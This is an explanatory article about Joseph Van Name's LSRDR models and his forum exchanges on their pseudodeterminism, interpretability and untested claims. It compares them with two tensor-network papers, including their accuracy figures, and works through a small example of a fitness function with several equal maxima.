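On replacing neural networks, Van Name said that his generalized LSRDRs were starting to behave like deeper networks, but that he still had to expand what they could do without losing pseudodeterminism. In the meantime, he said, they might serve as narrow AI for specific problems or as layers in larger systems. He did not offer an MNIST result. He wrote that anyone comparing the capabilities of the two kinds of model should also test them on evaluating block ciphers and on solving NP-complete problems in the average case. He said the post was difficult because it was mathematical, and that he would much rather discuss the mathematics than the difficulty.

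Asking for tests on tasks that suit LSRDRs was reasonable, since researchers chose the usual benchmarks with neural networks in mind. But neural networks are not the standard tools for finding cliques or testing ciphers, so outperforming them at either task would prove little. Comparing LSRDRs with the specialized algorithms people already use would be more informative.

The reader thanked Van Name, said the answer had clarified a lot, and argued that if LSRDRs were useful, he should be able to show it. The reader suggested that a post could open with the text embedding, then describe its repeatability and lack of noise compared with neural networks, and only then give the mathematics. Mathematicians would know whether the post was worth their time, and other people could upvote it and share it with mathematical friends. This went further than the January 2024 advice about openings, because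 the reader wanted a result at the top as well as an explanation. The reader also named two possibly related papers on tensor networks and thought their authors read LessWrong.

Van Name rejected the advice. He wrote that he would have thought it worth reading about a function that people can maximize without gradient ascent and that can solve NP-complete problems in the average case. He also wrote that the quality of content is "inversely proportional to the number of views", gave a CoComelon nursery rhyme video as his example, and added that popular things are "usually garbage". He linked to his word embedding post but said he did not want to collaborate with people who were unwilling to read it, especially academics, because he said universities "promote violence and refuse to acknowledge any wrongdoing". He did not discuss the two papers.

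### What the two papers measured

A tensor network expresses one large table of numbers as several smaller tables multiplied together. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural network based on this idea, called a χ-net. In each layer, two matrices act on the same input, and the network multiplies the two results entry by entry. If one matrix produces x + y and the other x − y, the product is x² − y². The whole network is therefore a polynomial (of degree up to 8 with three layers), and researchers can analyse it from its weights alone. Ordinary networks use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and does not allow this kind of algebra.

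The second paper, *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025), replaces the weight matrices in existing types of network with chains of smaller tensors. It gives the example of a 1,000×1,000 matrix, which has a million entries. A chain of three tensors can approximate some matrices of that size with 44,000 entries.

Both papers compare accuracy with an ordinary network on images of digits. SVHN, a harder relative of MNIST, consists of photographs of house numbers.

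| Paper | Test | Tensor-based network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooms and colleagues | SVHN, 1 layer | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| | SVHN, 2 layers | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| | SVHN, 3 layers | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| | SVHN, 4 layers | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Hamreras and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional network | 97.79%, 19,002 parameters | 98.22%, 63,050 parameters |
| | MNIST, average of five runs | 97.86% | 97.93% |

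The χ-net's accuracy trails by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. The smaller MNIST network made 221 mistakes on the 10,000 test images and the larger one 178, a modest loss of accuracy for removing 70 per cent of the parameters. Readers can see from such figures how much accuracy the more structured design loses.

Dooms and colleagues chose SVHN because linear models already do well on MNIST, whereas a linear model scores only 23 per cent on SVHN. LSRDRs are linear models, so they had a reasonable chance of doing well on MNIST, the test the reader had suggested.

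The evidence on interpretability is less complete. Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70 per cent of the internal dimensions of a three-layer χ-net without losing accuracy. The most important remaining patterns included edge detectors and rough digit shapes. They could also explain how the model classified a 3 that looked rather like a 9. One pattern counted strongly towards 9, but many weaker ones counted against it. They did not try to explain the ordinary network's answers in a comparable way, so the paper doesn't measure how much more interpretable the χ-net is.

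Hamreras and colleagues ran such a comparison, and the tensor-based network did worse. For each of 32 internal features, they took the 100 test images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest, measured what share of each group showed the same digit, and kept the higher share. The average was 83 per cent for the tensor-based network and 93 per cent for an ordinary network of matched width. Without that comparison, 83 per cent would have looked like good evidence for interpretability. They concluded that tensor-based networks are not inherently more selective, and argued instead that the chain of tensors gives researchers more intermediate stages to inspect. The reader had called the paper mostly position and theory, but may not have seen these experiments, since the current version cites work from 2026.

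This line of work has since extended to language models, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) covers a method for writing an entire transformer as a single input-dependent tensor.

### What Van Name had reported

The clique problem has simple benchmarks. In a random graph of 1,000 nodes, where each pair has a 50% chance of sharing an edge, the largest clique usually has 15 nodes. A greedy method, which keeps adding any node joined to all those already chosen, usually stops at about 10. If LSRDRs regularly found cliques of 13, readers could see that the method was good. Van Name told the reader that LSRDRs could solve such problems in the average case, but he gave no clique sizes or failure rates, so nobody could tell whether they beat the greedy method.

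The post on graphs, *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices*, suggests another use that would need the same kind of test. For a process that moves randomly between states, an LSRDR should find the set of d states within which the process is most likely to stay for a long time.

Two of Van Name's claims also conflict on hard graphs. If the fitness function always had a single local maximum, that maximum always gave the best group of nodes, and training always reached it quickly, LSRDRs would solve an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. Van Name does not expect this, so at least one of these properties must fail on some graphs. Van Name accepted the general point in *Joseph Van Name's Shortform*, writing that one can find global optima only for "sufficiently easy objective functions".

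Word embeddings also have standard tests, such as measuring how well an embedding's similarities match people's ratings of word pairs. Van Name linked the reader to a theorem about optimal embeddings, which doesn't replace such a score. An embedding can come out the same every time it is trained and still place "cup" closer to "cloud" than to "mug".

A tool for evaluating ciphers needs to be tested on cases with known answers. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of a cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling, and an LSRDR that reliably separated breakable versions of AES from the full cipher would be measuring something about security. Van Name reported that the models that evaluate AES are "very easy to train", which is a different property from measuring security. In another note, on a small cryptographic example, he wrote that training sometimes reached a bad local maximum and sometimes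 a good one. The good one was always the same, and he could interpret it completely. That is a success for interpretation, but the training was not pseudodeterministic in the strict sense, because some runs ended at a bad maximum.

In the small test of similarity between two neural networks, Van Name did compare them with random vectors, and he found the networks less alike. But he published no scores, and he did not report how similar two of his own models were after training on the same random strings. If his models are pseudodeterministic, they should match almost perfectly. He would still need to report their accuracy, because two models that always give the same output, whatever the input, also match perfectly.

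One of Van Name's shortform notes describes a classifier that could be tested on MNIST. It receives a vector and returns a probability for each label, so it could take the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image and choose among ten digits. Its fitness function is the sum of two terms, G and R. Van Name wrote that he wants to maximize G, but that G alone typically does not lead to the same model each time, so he added R to make the training repeatable. Measuring the classifier's accuracy with and without R would show how much pseudodeterminism reduces it, but the note gives no accuracy for either version.

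Another shortform reader asked for a practical example of a method that reshapes vectors into matrices, and asked why a matrix would be easier to interpret and why principal component analysis would not be enough. Van Name suggested taking the vector for a word out of context and turning it into a matrix whose columns represent the word's meanings in different contexts. He was proposing a test rather than reporting a result, since he had wondered earlier in the thread how well the method would separate those contexts.

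Van Name acknowledged that his models "currently do not perform as well as neural networks for most tasks", and that in language processing he could not get them to do more than a word embedding. He added that LSRDRs could do some things he had not seen neural networks do, such as reduce the dimensionality of tensors. In the 2025 post, he also conceded that generalized LSRDRs did not yet match modern AI, and that he did not know how far he could improve them while keeping them interpretable. If they never caught up, he thought they might still help with interpretability "a little bit", as narrow tools or as components of general AI.

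### The exchange on unique optima

A later shortform exchange followed the note with Van Name's symmetry theorem for models built from quantum operators. A reader hoped that the note would attract attention and asked whether Van Name was sacrificing something else for properties such as pseudodeterminism.

Van Name said yes. He said developers would probably have to rebuild AI from the beginning, and he was not sure that all of it would work. He had trained pseudodeterministic models with several layers for classification, word embeddings and cipher evaluation, but had not managed to train pseudodeterministic transformers or convolutional networks. He also thought that each update might need all the training data. Hamreras and colleagues updated their convolutional MNIST networks after every 128 images, or about 469 times per pass through the 60,000 training images. Using all the data for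 each update would allow only one update per pass. He called trading performance for interpretability "exactly what we want for AI safety".

A reader then singled out the claim that the fitness function typically has only one local maximum. "A lot hinges on this", the reader wrote, and asked how Van Name had run the experiments. Van Name replied that he generated the data points at random and, if repeated runs always reached the same maximum, presumed that there was only one. He said he was redoing the experiments and could get more than one maximum only with models built from a single real matrix. Even then, two runs had a high chance of reaching the same one. He added that progress was slow because people didn't seem interested.

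The reader replied, "I'm interested in this!" and asked whether Van Name had tried to construct data that produced several maxima. The reader worried that most random examples might have one maximum while an important subset had several. Van Name had not looked into this much. He found the problem interesting but had higher priorities, and he doubted such data would look natural or teach him much.

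Data of this kind are easy to construct for models with a single matrix A. The fitness is higher when A sends each input closer to its intended output, ignoring signs. Suppose the data contain two pairs, where (1, 0) should go to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1). Then diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) are equally good, although the first leaves (1, 1) unchanged and the second sends it to (1, −1). Gradient ascent cannot move from one to the other, because the second diagonal entry would have to pass through zero, where the fitness is minus infinity, so two runs from random starts agree half the time. With ten such directions there are 512 equally good models, and two runs agree about once in 512 times.

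Complex numbers let the second entry go around zero, but they don't solve the problem, because every complex number of absolute value 1 is an equally good place for it to stop. Random data would almost never have this form, so Van Name's experiments could miss it.

Van Name wrote that if several maxima appeared, the model probably needed more matrices, so that the maxima would merge. That remedy works here. With two matrices, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), the model sends each input to the right output and discards the relationship between the two directions, which the data do not determine. If the operator's size is defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the score before taking logarithms rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the best model is unique.

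He also reported a stronger form of repeatability, in which two models that started differently but received the same data points in the same order grew closer even if neither converged. This is good evidence that the starting point stops mattering, but it doesn't show whether the order of the data still matters. Van Name was confident about these simple models partly because the most similar models are linear ones with a single optimum. He was less confident about deeper models, and wrote that pseudodeterminism becomes "increasingly fragile" as the objective function gets more sophisticated. He said it was trivial to break and difficult to retain in the models he most wanted to work on.
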